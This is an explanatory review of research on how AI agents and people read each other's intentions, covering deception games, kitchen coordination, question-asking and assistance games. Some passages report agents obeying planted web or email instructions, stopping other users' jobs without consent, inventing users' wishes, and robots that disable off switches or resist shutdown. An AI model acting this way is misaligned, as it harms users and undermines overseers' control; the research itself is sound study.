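The simplified version has five players, two of whom are saboteurs and know each other. In each round, a leader picks a team for a mission, each team member secretly votes for it to pass or fail, and a single "fail" vote makes it fail. The players then discuss what happened. One honest player, the investigator, tries to name both saboteurs from the discussion and the record of teams, public votes and results.

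The investigator has to use second-order theory of mind by asking what each player wants others to believe and why. A saboteur who says "we can't be sure yet" may be telling the truth but also trying to delay an accusation.

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 games. They then tested it and four larger models that had no special training on 25 other games. The table shows in how many games each model identified both saboteurs and nobody else.

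| | All games (25) | Three-round games (10) | Four-round games (5) | Five-round games (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained detector | 18 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

Random guessing would solve about four of the 25 games. The best systems did far better but still failed in 28% of games, and the weakest of the larger models failed in 52%. With so few games, a lead of two or three means little. The larger models also did worse in five-round games than in three-round ones, despite having more evidence. That comparison is based on even fewer games in each group.

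At the end of each of the 25 games, Claude named two of the four other players as saboteurs. It correctly identified 40 of the 50 saboteurs and wrongly accused 10 of the 50 honest players. Of the players it cleared, 80% were honest.

A hunter could act on that, since 80% is well above the 54.5% threshold. But 80% would not be enough if the loss from being let down were more than four times the gain from success.

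Deception in these games may be easier to detect than real deception. Language models wrote all the dialogue, following tactics that the researchers' system assigned, such as withholding information or making a reverse accusation. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogue may lack the hesitations and emotional cues of real deceivers. The trained detector also had the advantage of training on games from the same source, and the table shows only the best of several versions.

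The researchers then tried the trained detectors on 20 games between people, with six players and a fuller set of roles. Depending on the training method, the detectors named both saboteurs in 20% to 47% of games, compared with 10% by chance. The untrained model named both in 20% of games with one prompt and 40% with another. Training improved the detectors' guesses from round to round, but it didn't reliably improve their final answer. The researchers didn't test the four larger models on these games.

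### When someone else supplies the cue

The deceiver may be someone other than the person whose intention the agent is trying to read. An agent that browses the web or handles email for an honest user may come across text that a stranger has planted so that the agent will mistake it for the user's wish. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of the page or email as text, so it has to keep track of who wrote what.

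A stranger's web page usually reads the same whatever the user wants, so it shouldn't change the agent's view of her intention. The agent makes a mistake if it treats a sentence on that page like the hunter's remark about a big dinner, which was evidence about the hunter's intention.

Agents still take unauthorized actions fairly often when an attacker plants instructions. In the failure-prone tasks of Zhang, Li and colleagues' 2026 study of overstepping, they did so in 17.6% of the runs with planted instructions. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 17.6% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 86%. Real attempts on the same agent are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

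Other agents can pass on false goals too. Saad and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report that found that agents working toward a shared goal don't reliably distrust instructions from a deceptive partner. An agent that would question a strange request on a web page may accept the same request from a teammate, because teammates usually know something about what the user wants.

An agent can't solve the problem by ignoring everything other people write. If a user asks it to deal with an email from her landlord, she wants it to act on some of the landlord's requests, but she probably hasn't said which. If the email asks for this month's rent, she most likely wants the agent to pay it. If it also asks for a copy of her passport, the agent has much less evidence of what she wants.

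## How does misreading harm coordination between people and AI agents?

When a person and an agent work side by side, the agent's wrong guess about what the person intends changes what the person does next, and the agent may misread that too. An agent that emails someone's passport to the landlord, by contrast, has made a single mistake that its user can identify.

Suppose a person and a robot share a narrow kitchen. One pot of soup is ready to serve, a second pot needs an onion, and the plates and onions are on the same counter. The person walks to the counter for a plate. The robot infers that she is fetching an onion, so it gets a plate too. They have duplicated each other's work, and the second pot is still empty. They collide at the soup, then both step back and wait.

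When a person and a robot have mistakenly chosen the same job, trying to fix the mistake can prolong it. Suppose each switches to the other job with probability *s*, without consulting the other. The conflict ends only if exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of 2*s*(1 − *s*). If *s* is 0.5, this takes two attempts on average. If *s* is 0.9, the probability falls to 0.18, and they need between five and six attempts on average. If the robot always kept its job and only the person switched, again with a probability of 0.9, they would need about 1.1. A robot that always gives way therefore coordinates poorly with a person who usually gives way too.

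### Measuring poor coordination

The most common measure of coordination is the team's score, such as the number of dishes a pair delivers in Overcooked. The score also depends on skill, because a fast agent can deliver many dishes while ignoring its partner.

Collisions are a more direct measure. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts them per delivery, so a pair with six collisions scores 2 if it delivers three dishes and 0.5 if it delivers twelve. But partners can also avoid collisions by standing still. Measuring idle time would reveal this, though it would also count a cook who is sensibly waiting for the soup to finish.

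Researchers also ask people how smoothly the work went. Kang and colleagues measured this "coordination fluency" on a seven-point scale. In their tests with 40 people, the same agent had the best scores, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest fluency ratings.

Such agreement may arise partly because people judge a partner by the result. In McDonald and Gonzalez's *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people rated AI partners in Overcooked on a 21-point scale. Predictability ratings were 0.9 points higher for each extra dish a pair delivered, after adjusting for the kitchen and the type of partner. Predictable partners may also have helped people deliver more.

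In the same experiment, participants' preferences sometimes differed from what scored best. For each of two kinds of job, participants could encourage an agent to do it, discourage the agent from doing it, or stay neutral. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, which makes an agent easier to predict, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some indication that people value predictability over the score. But participants had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations, so many may not have known which scored best.

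### Private conventions

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. It never has to work out what an unfamiliar partner intends, because its partner follows the same habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, two copies might learn always to walk clockwise, while another pair learns to walk anticlockwise. Both habits work well, but an agent from one pair will keep running into an agent from the other. A human partner has never seen either convention. (The private codes that agents developed in OvercookedV2 caused the same kind of trouble.)

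Kang and colleagues measured the harm to coordination by training self-play agents ten times from different random starting points. They then paired agents from separate runs, and did the same with agents trained by their own method, state blocking. The table shows average scores.

| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its copy | Self-play agent with a stranger | State-blocking agent with its copy | State-blocking agent with a stranger |
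|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |

The strangers in the table came from another run of the same training method, so they were as skilled as the copies. In another game, four agents had to go to four different destinations. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with strangers. There are 24 ways to assign four destinations to four agents, and separate training runs settled on different assignments.

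State blocking gives an agent more varied partners to practise with. It penalizes each practice partner for getting close to certain situations, such as standing in a particular spot, so the partner has to find another way to do the job. The method gradually stops blocking situations the task requires, such as picking up an ingredient. Without these partners, the agent's score with unfamiliar partners in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38.

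The benefit carried over to people. In one-minute games with the 40 participants, the state-blocking agent outscored all six alternatives in all five kitchens. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

In an earlier experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez, 59 people played 45-second rounds with two agents, one trained by ordinary self-play and one trained to behave in many different ways. In four of the five kitchens, people delivered significantly more dishes with the second agent, and most preferred it. In the fifth kitchen, one cook did all the jobs that the training varied, so the training added little variety to how the two cooks worked together.

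Adding a second person makes coordination harder to learn because the agent must also adapt to whatever the two people work out between themselves. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) tested an agent that learned to recognize how a team was working and steer it toward patterns that had scored well in training. Ten people played alone with the agent and 20 played in pairs, and none could talk while playing. They also played with two agents that had trained with varied partners but had not learned to steer the team.

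The steering agent significantly outscored both other agents in only two of six combinations of kitchen and team size. In a kitchen where ingredients had to pass through a long chain of steps, one person and the steering agent scored an average of 251.4, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 with the other agents. In Forced Coordination, two people scored 479.1 with the steering agent, compared with 435.1 and 423.0 with the others. Despite the higher scores, people who played in pairs trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

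An agent trained through self-play can score poorly with unfamiliar partners without having misread their intentions. It may not estimate its partner's goal, and may only have learned a habit that suits one kind of partner. But a person working with the agent does try to interpret its moves, and the habit can easily mislead her.

### How well do people read an agent?

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, ran experiments with about 1,000 people to test how well people infer an agent's goal and whether an agent does better when it anticipates their inferences.

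In one example, a person and an agent need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The person is closer to the hydrant than to the extinguisher. If the agent expects her to take the nearest tool regardless of what it does, it will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If it expects her to watch what it does and adapt, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to her, which is quicker for the team.

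The main experiments used a small grid on which each player could reach one star and one triangle. The pair earned points only if both reached the same shape, without colliding, within 20 moves. They could see each other but not talk.

To model how people move, the researchers gave 190 participants a suggested shape to reach and recorded 30 games from each. A neural network trained on these games predicted 79% of the moves of people outside the training data, while a model that assumed people always took the shortest path predicted 45%. Even with a suggested goal, both players reached the same shape in only 55.0% of games. They collided in 15.8% and ended at different shapes in 25.6%.

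The next step was to model what a person believes about the agent. In economics, a level-0 player ignores what others are doing, and a level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level-0. Yu and colleagues modelled people as level-1, except that their simulated person expects the agent to move as the recorded people did, mistakes included, instead of always taking the best route. She updates her belief about the agent after each move by Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning.

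People had trouble inferring an agent's goal from its moves. After watching four to eight moves by an agent that wasn't trying to reveal its goal, they picked the right one of two goals only about 55% to 60% of the time. In a simpler grid, 200 people were right 59.4% of the time. Chance was 50% in both cases.

The belief model was also a weak predictor of individual guesses. In the simpler grid, it matched people's guesses 57.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model in which the agent moved perfectly. But predicting that everyone would guess correctly would have matched 59.4% of the time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people's beliefs were very noisy.

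Even so, accounting for those beliefs helped. The researchers trained an agent with a simulated partner who read its moves in this way and responded to them. Each of 400 people then played 30 games with either this agent or one of four alternatives. People scored significantly higher with this agent than with any of the others, including one trained with a realistic simulated partner who ignored the agent's moves.

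In simulations, the new agent averaged 0.77 points with a partner who read its moves, compared with 0.66 for the agent trained with an inattentive partner. With a partner who paid no attention, the new agent averaged 0.58 and the other agent 0.63. The new agent is therefore the better choice on average if more than about a third of partners pay attention.

The participants seemed to be paying attention to what the agent did. A model that based each person's goal on what they had seen the agent do predicted 73.2% of their moves in the final experiment, compared with 61.2% for a model that assigned goals at random. In one layout, the new agent stepped upward to show that it was heading for the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. The self-play agent stepped downward, which favoured neither shape clearly, and 5 of 13 people ended at the same shape as the agent. The researchers chose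 this layout to illustrate a large difference. In another layout, most of the agents waited until the person had shown a clear preference, and there was little difference between them.

Beliefs were barely better than guesses, at 55% to 60%, when agents made no effort to be understood. An agent that practises with an attentive partner does better when its moves are easy to read. Much of the gain from using such beliefs may therefore come from more legible motion.

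### The same agent at two speeds

People may find an agent's moves clear at one speed and hard to follow at another. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez had people play Overcooked with an agent trained through self-play, at one of two speeds. For 91 people, the agent chose an action on every frame. For another 85, the researchers slowed it so that the gaps between its actions matched those of human players. They also collected games from 62 pairs of people.

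The ratio of the mixed team's score to that of human pairs or AI pairs, whichever was higher, was 0.13 at machine speed and 0.75 at human speed. A ratio above 1 would mean that people and the agent did better together than either did with their own kind.

Roessling and colleagues conclude that slowing the agent did not improve overall team performance. AI pairs outscored human pairs at full speed but not when slowed, so the second figure comes from an easier comparison and doesn't mean that the team's score rose almost sixfold. Mixed teams scored lower than human pairs at both speeds.

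The partners did share the work more evenly at human speed, with a measure of evenness rising from 1.27 to 1.39. People did more of every job than the agent at machine speed, but at human speed the agent put more of the onions in the pot, while people did more of the plating and delivering.

Timing can be a cue to intention. A cook who hesitates between two counters probably hasn't decided what to do next, and her partner can respond by taking either job. This cue may fail when one partner acts many times faster than the other. The agent had practised only with partners who acted as often as it did, so a person who stopped to think would have looked like a partner standing still for many frames. The agent's hesitations may have been too short for the person to notice.

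The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Slowing the agent also made the game more like the agent's training and gave people more time to get out of its way. To separate these effects, researchers could train an agent with slow partners and run it at both speeds, asking people during play what they thought it was about to do. Sheng and Paleja avoided the problem by making their game wait until every player had chosen an action. Their scores are therefore a cleaner test of coordination, but their game is less like a real kitchen.

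### A new teammate in the chat

The harm from misreading is harder to measure in an office than in a game. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues interviewed 17 people at a large technology company that had added an AI agent to more than 20 teams over five months. The agent could read team chats and documents, file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people without being asked.

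The AI agent often misread what people were doing. When colleagues were brainstorming, it created documents that nobody wanted or opened. When they were having a lively debate, it suggested a meeting that neither side had asked for, and someone had to decline it. It took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to the tone. Once, it treated differences between successive versions of documents as errors and left a string of comments, which developers lost time dealing with the next morning.

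People also misread the agent. On these teams, an emoji reaction could mean that someone had seen a problem and was handling it, but the agent added reactions without doing anything further. One participant described a "bystander effect", in which colleagues stopped answering requests for help because they assumed someone else was already helping.

It was also hard to tell whether corrections had taken effect. One participant could tell the agent to respond less, and it would agree, but she couldn't see what, if anything, had changed in its memory. Its agreement therefore gave her little indication of what it would do next, though a human colleague's usually would.

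Some of the damage did not come from misread intentions. Several people felt that the agent was watching them, and some moved sensitive conversations to private chats. Others resented having the agent imposed on them. To protect privacy, the developers had also stopped the agent from using private conversations in group chats, so it lacked context that some people wanted it to have. An agent that understood everyone perfectly might make the feeling of surveillance worse.

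The interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Qadri and colleagues deliberately recruited people with both positive and negative views, and four of the 17 had used the agent for only a week. Some participants found the agent very useful. In one case, it recovered a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the tech lead approved the document.

### One agent for each person

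When several people share a task, each may have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served everyone, using simulated users. In one setting, four to 16 users were placing a shared food order or making a group booking, and one of them had made a specific request, such as having only a side dish.

The single agent honoured the request 88% of the time on Claude Opus 5 and 75% on Claude Sonnet 5. Teams whose agents could message each other honoured it 44% and 37% of the time, respectively.

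Part of this gap arose because the agent placing the order often acted before reading the request. Across four models, that agent had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but the request was in the text it was working from in only 47% to 67% of them. The agent's order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in that text, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not. This resembles cue occlusion more than misreading.

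Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule in the software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, the Opus teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these cases, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them unchanged. The Sonnet teams honoured it in 62.3% with the rule and 30.3% without it.

Agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. For example, an agent might tell the others that a colleague is happy to skip dessert when she has said nothing about it. This could mislead every other agent about what she wants. A Claude model found such claims in 58% of runs with Opus and 53% with Sonnet, but the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones.

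The study doesn't show that the invented claims caused the failures. When the researchers gave the agents a set of house rules, the share of requests honoured rose to 58% for Opus and 61% for Sonnet. The share of runs with unsupported claims barely changed, so a drop in invented claims can't explain the improvement.

In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, agents also made at least one change that went against the request, such as removing the item the user had asked for. The house rules for food orders told agents not to change someone else's items unless that person's agent agreed first, but in a large share of runs, agents edited other people's items without first hearing from their agents. Paliskara and colleagues conclude that the agents had been told what was expected but didn't do it.

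In another setting, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic when the facts about each patient arrived over several calls. When Opus teams failed to book a patient in time, it was usually because they didn't act on the facts. In 80% of these failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Firmer instructions about booking, and about acting on information from relatives, raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

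In a third setting, agents acting for researchers shared a limited computing budget, and many of them did nothing. In teams of four Sonnet agents, 66% took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. This idleness seems to come from nobody taking charge of the budget. Agents run by GPT and Qwen models were more assertive, and stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Measured by team score, this is better coordination, but a researcher whose job was stopped would probably disagree.

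An agent can harm one person by successfully helping another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) describes simulations in which an agent tried to increase one person's ability to affect their surroundings, without inferring any particular goal. The agent's help could significantly reduce another person's influence and rewards. Training the agent to support both people reduced the problem, but the person it was first meant to help then did less well.

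## When should an agent ask or test instead of guessing?

When the person in the narrow kitchen walks to the counter, the robot may not know whether she wants a plate or an onion. It can act on its best guess, wait and watch, ask her, or do something that will lead her to reveal more.

An agent that guesses can still account for its uncertainty. In *High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making*, by Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, an agent calculates how useful each of its actions would be for every subtask the person might be doing, and weights those values by how probable each subtask is given what it has observed. It can then choose an action that is fairly useful for every subtask over one that is ideal only for the most likely subtask. But it calculates each value as if it will know the person's subtask from the next step on. The formula therefore ignores how informative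 an action would be, so the agent never has a reason to ask.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a hunter thinks his partner is equally likely to go for the stag or for hares. If he has to choose now, he hunts hares and gets 0. If he asks and gets a truthful answer, half the time he joins a successful stag hunt and gets 1, and otherwise he hunts hares and gets 0. The answer therefore raises his average by 0.5. He should ask if calling out would lower his average by less than that, for example by scaring off game.

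This is the *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language model agents in this form:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now.

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, if any does. A question's value depends on how sure the hunter already is.

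| Probability that the partner hunts stag | Average payoff without asking | Average payoff after a truthful answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 54.5% | 0 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 88% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Asking is most valuable when the probability is 54.5%, where the hunter is indifferent between the two hunts. If asking lowers his payoff by 0.2, he should ask when the probability is between 20% and about 83%, and otherwise act on what he believes.

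The hunter could also wait. If he starts at 50%, a clear view of his partner's first minute of walking is worth 0.37, so asking is worth only 0.13 more than watching. If asking lowers his payoff by 0.2 and watching doesn't lower it, he should watch.

A question is worth less when the answer may be wrong. If the partner's answer is right 90% of the time, the question's value falls from 0.5 to 0.39 for the hunter at 50%, and from 0.14 to 0.04 for the hunter at 88%. *CAPTURE* (2026) derives a rule for when every mistake is equally bad: the agent should ask if its chance of a mistake is greater than the answer's error rate plus the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. If the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong and the user's answers are wrong 10% of the time, the agent should ask as long as asking is less than a fifth as bad as a mistake.

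Many systems use a simpler method, asking whenever the agent's confidence is below a fixed level, but this ignores the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, the agent could earn 1 point for identifying an animal or 10 for identifying a patient's illness. If the agent is 80% sure, a question that settles the answer raises its expected score by 0.2 points for the animal and 2 for the illness. Across tests that also included choosing flights and shopping online, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers chose the penalty for each question, whereas a deployed agent would have to estimate how much its user minds being interrupted.

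### Assistance games

The hunter asks because a better decision benefits him. An agent that works for someone else needs a reason to care about the answer, and *assistance games* provide one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines them as games in which a person and a robot take turns acting and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's goal, which only the person knows and the robot has to infer.

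A robot can do badly by pursuing the wrong goal, so it benefits from information about the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this to a robot that can disable its own off switch. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.2 on average. If the robot leaves the switch working, and the person knows whether the plan is bad and stops it if so, for a value of 0, the average rises to 0.6. A robot that was certain of its plan would gain nothing by leaving the choice to the person.

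Uncertainty isn't enough if the robot misinterprets what the person does. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and are building one of two shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot starts out 70% sure of B, but the person wants A, so she puts a block at the side.

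The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Under that assumption, someone who wanted A would certainly have made that move, and someone who wanted B would have made it half the time. The robot's probability for A therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.46. The robot still favours B, so it puts a block on top and completes B, the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have completed B from the side. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, it completes B whichever move she makes.

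Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that a person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted B, she would therefore put the block on top, because putting it at the side could suggest A. So when she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants A, however sure of B it was before.

The main objection to assistance games is that they rely on a correct model of the person. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot then takes the risky action whatever she says, because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. The loss of 50 occurs 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than anyone can gain from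 the game.

Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot never calculates that stopping is better. An off switch that the robot must obey raises the average to 0.9, as long as the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch works. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if it has information that the person lacks.

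A robot can test its model of a person before relying on it. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot first follows the person's orders for a set number of steps, then checks whether its model predicted them. He objects that if the check covers only some kinds of error, the robot will not respond to correction about the others.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that treats people's moves as signals is easier to control even if its model of them is inaccurate. This seems right for the blocks, where a person who understands the robot can always get the shape she wants. But someone who wants B and ignores the robot will start with a block at the side half the time, and the robot will then misread her. They also don't address Carey's sign error, because they assume that the robot knows what each goal is worth.

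How an assistant models the person also matters in practice. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants to help build structures in Minecraft without telling them which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs was the goal. Assistants trained with simulated people who acted rationally, or nearly so, did worst when tested with other simulated people.

### Do language model agents ask at the right time?

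Language model agents often guess when they should ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes several earlier studies. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations got longer. In another, when agents lacked a detail they needed to use a tool, they tended to make it up. Zhang, Li and colleagues similarly found that agents rarely asked before they overstepped.

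An agent can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point, so the results wouldn't depend on whether the agent thought to ask. For the set of tasks where timing mattered most, the table shows the percentage that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

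| When the agent got the missing information | Goal was unclear | Source of data was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 |
| Never | 40 | 33 |

Information about the goal helped only if it arrived almost immediately. Gulati and colleagues say that information about data stays useful until about halfway through the task, but by then it raised success only from 33% to 36%. They also say that late answers of any kind leave the agent worse off than no answer, but in their coding tasks with a missing rule, agents that learned the rule 90% of the way through solved 68%, compared with 56% for those that never learned it.

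The researchers then let three models decide whether and when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help an agent decide when to ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher levels of reasoning effort. The researchers think it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

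Their own program, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's replies and applies the value-of-information rule. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked, so the extra questions did not satisfy more preferences.

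REVOIR also lets an assistant act and wait for a correction. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure which of two formats a user wants for a table. Answering a question would take her one minute, and correcting the wrong format would take two. Acting would take 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 minutes of her time on average, so the assistant should go ahead. If a correction took five minutes, acting would take 1.5 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. In a test with a small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. The users in all these tests were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

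*CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming. It looks for choices that would change how the finished program behaves, and asks the developer only about those the conversation hasn't settled. This improved the questions four coding agents asked, but the researchers leave its effect on developers' effort to future work.

### How many questions will people put up with?

The best field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

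New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to prefer stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving everything in advance. But users who found the product tiresome may have stopped using it. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the data don't show how users felt about the agent's questions.

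Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated requests for approval can burden people, and that a request achieves little if the person lacks the time or knowledge to judge it. The burden grows when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a developer with two coding agents. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine two discounts. Both have stopped work, and she can answer only one at a time.

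In one mathematical model, an agent can ask, search old records for the answer, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records and, if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search has a 25% chance of success, the second about 17% and the third 10%.

An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can do that work while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When several agents send questions to one person, the best order for answering them depends on the whole queue, so the agents can't find that order by each rating the urgency of its own question.

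Wang and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the rule's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know their chances of finding an answer themselves.

### Critical decision points

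Sometimes a person can't easily answer a question, perhaps because she is talking to someone else. Her answer may also be incomplete. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, describe someone who tells a robot that she wants oatmeal, but not whether to use milk or water. Their robot learns people's goals by steering them toward *critical decision points*, situations where people with different goals would do different things next.

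For each goal, the robot estimates the probability of each action the person might take next. (If there are several ways to reach the goal, it averages over them.) It then compares every pair of goals and adds up the differences:

*M*(*s*) = Σ *D*(π*ᵢ*, π*ⱼ*), summed over all pairs of goals *i* and *j*.

Here *s* is the situation, π*ᵢ* is the set of probabilities for the next action under goal *i*, and *D* measures how much two such sets differ. Suppose *D* is 0 when two goals lead to the same action and 1 when they lead to entirely different actions. A cook might be making stew, salad or a smoothie. If all three require her to fetch a tomato next, *M* is 0. Once she has the tomato, it goes into a pan for stew, a bowl for salad or a blender for a smoothie. Each of the three pairs of goals now adds 1, so *M* is 3. A situation is a critical decision point if *M* is above a threshold that the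 designer chooses.

The sum doesn't depend on the probability the robot assigns to each goal. This keeps the robot from relying too much on a bad early guess, but it also means that two recipes the robot has almost ruled out count as much as the two it considers most likely.

To choose a move, the robot simulates sequences of its own and the person's actions. It scores each sequence for progress on the task and for how much it would reveal, and combines the two scores. It makes the first move of the best sequence, watches what the person does and plans again.

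In the cooking experiment, a person and a robot took turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knew which. The robot looked four moves ahead. It measured progress by how many recipes an action would suit, and information by how much the imagined actions would change its probabilities for the recipes. It gave information ten times the weight of progress. This led it to do the general jobs itself, such as fetching water or a spoon, which soon left the person with only the jobs that revealed the dish.

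Ghose and colleagues compared this with three other methods. Bayesian Delegation helps with whatever recipe currently seems most likely. Information gain mainly chooses moves that should change the robot's beliefs the most. The third is an earlier version of their own method that ignores what has already happened. The table shows how many unnecessary steps each method added, in simulation and in two demonstrations with a real robot.

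| Method | Simulation (average) | Kale and tomato smoothie | Nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Earlier version | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

A dish took an average of 18.7 steps when no mistakes were made. Bayesian Delegation added about 59% to that, while the new method added less than 4%. The new method usually made its last wrong guess around the middle of the task, earlier than the other methods did.

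The second experiment was a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots. The seeker knew the six to eight routes the hider might be following, but not which one it had chosen, and often couldn't see the hider. The seeker let itself be seen near a critical decision point, which made the hider take evasive action, and the seeker then moved out of sight. When the hider went back to its route, the seeker could watch which way it turned.

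In all four simulated settings, this seeker caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random and one that only tried to get close. In a real room, it took 27 steps on average, while the random seeker took 39 more steps and the one that tried to get close took 24 more.

The people in these experiments were either simulated or played by one of the researchers. They never made mistakes, never changed their goal, and always had a goal on the robot's list. The last two assumptions matter especially in hide-and-seek, because a real hider who had just seen the seeker might well choose another route. (*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) does allow a person's preferences to change from one round to the next, in a simpler setting.)

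In the cooking experiment, neither partner could wait, and it also didn't test a robot that asked questions. It therefore shows that steering worked better than other ways of choosing a move, but not that it works better than watching a little longer or asking, "What are you making?" Ghose and colleagues suggest using language to narrow down the goals and critical decision points to work out the details.

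### Is it fair to steer people in order to read them?

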